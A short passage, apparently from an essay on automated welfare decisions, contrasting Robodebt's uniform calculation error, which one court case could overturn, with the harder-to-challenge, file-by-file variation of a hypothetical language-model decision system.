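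None of the three systems used anything like a current language model. Robodebt's error was a division that Amato's lawyers could explain to a judge in one sentence. The system used the same division for everyone, so one case could undermine hundreds of thousands of debts. If a language model refused claimants for reasons that varied from file to file, a single test case might resolve few of the others.
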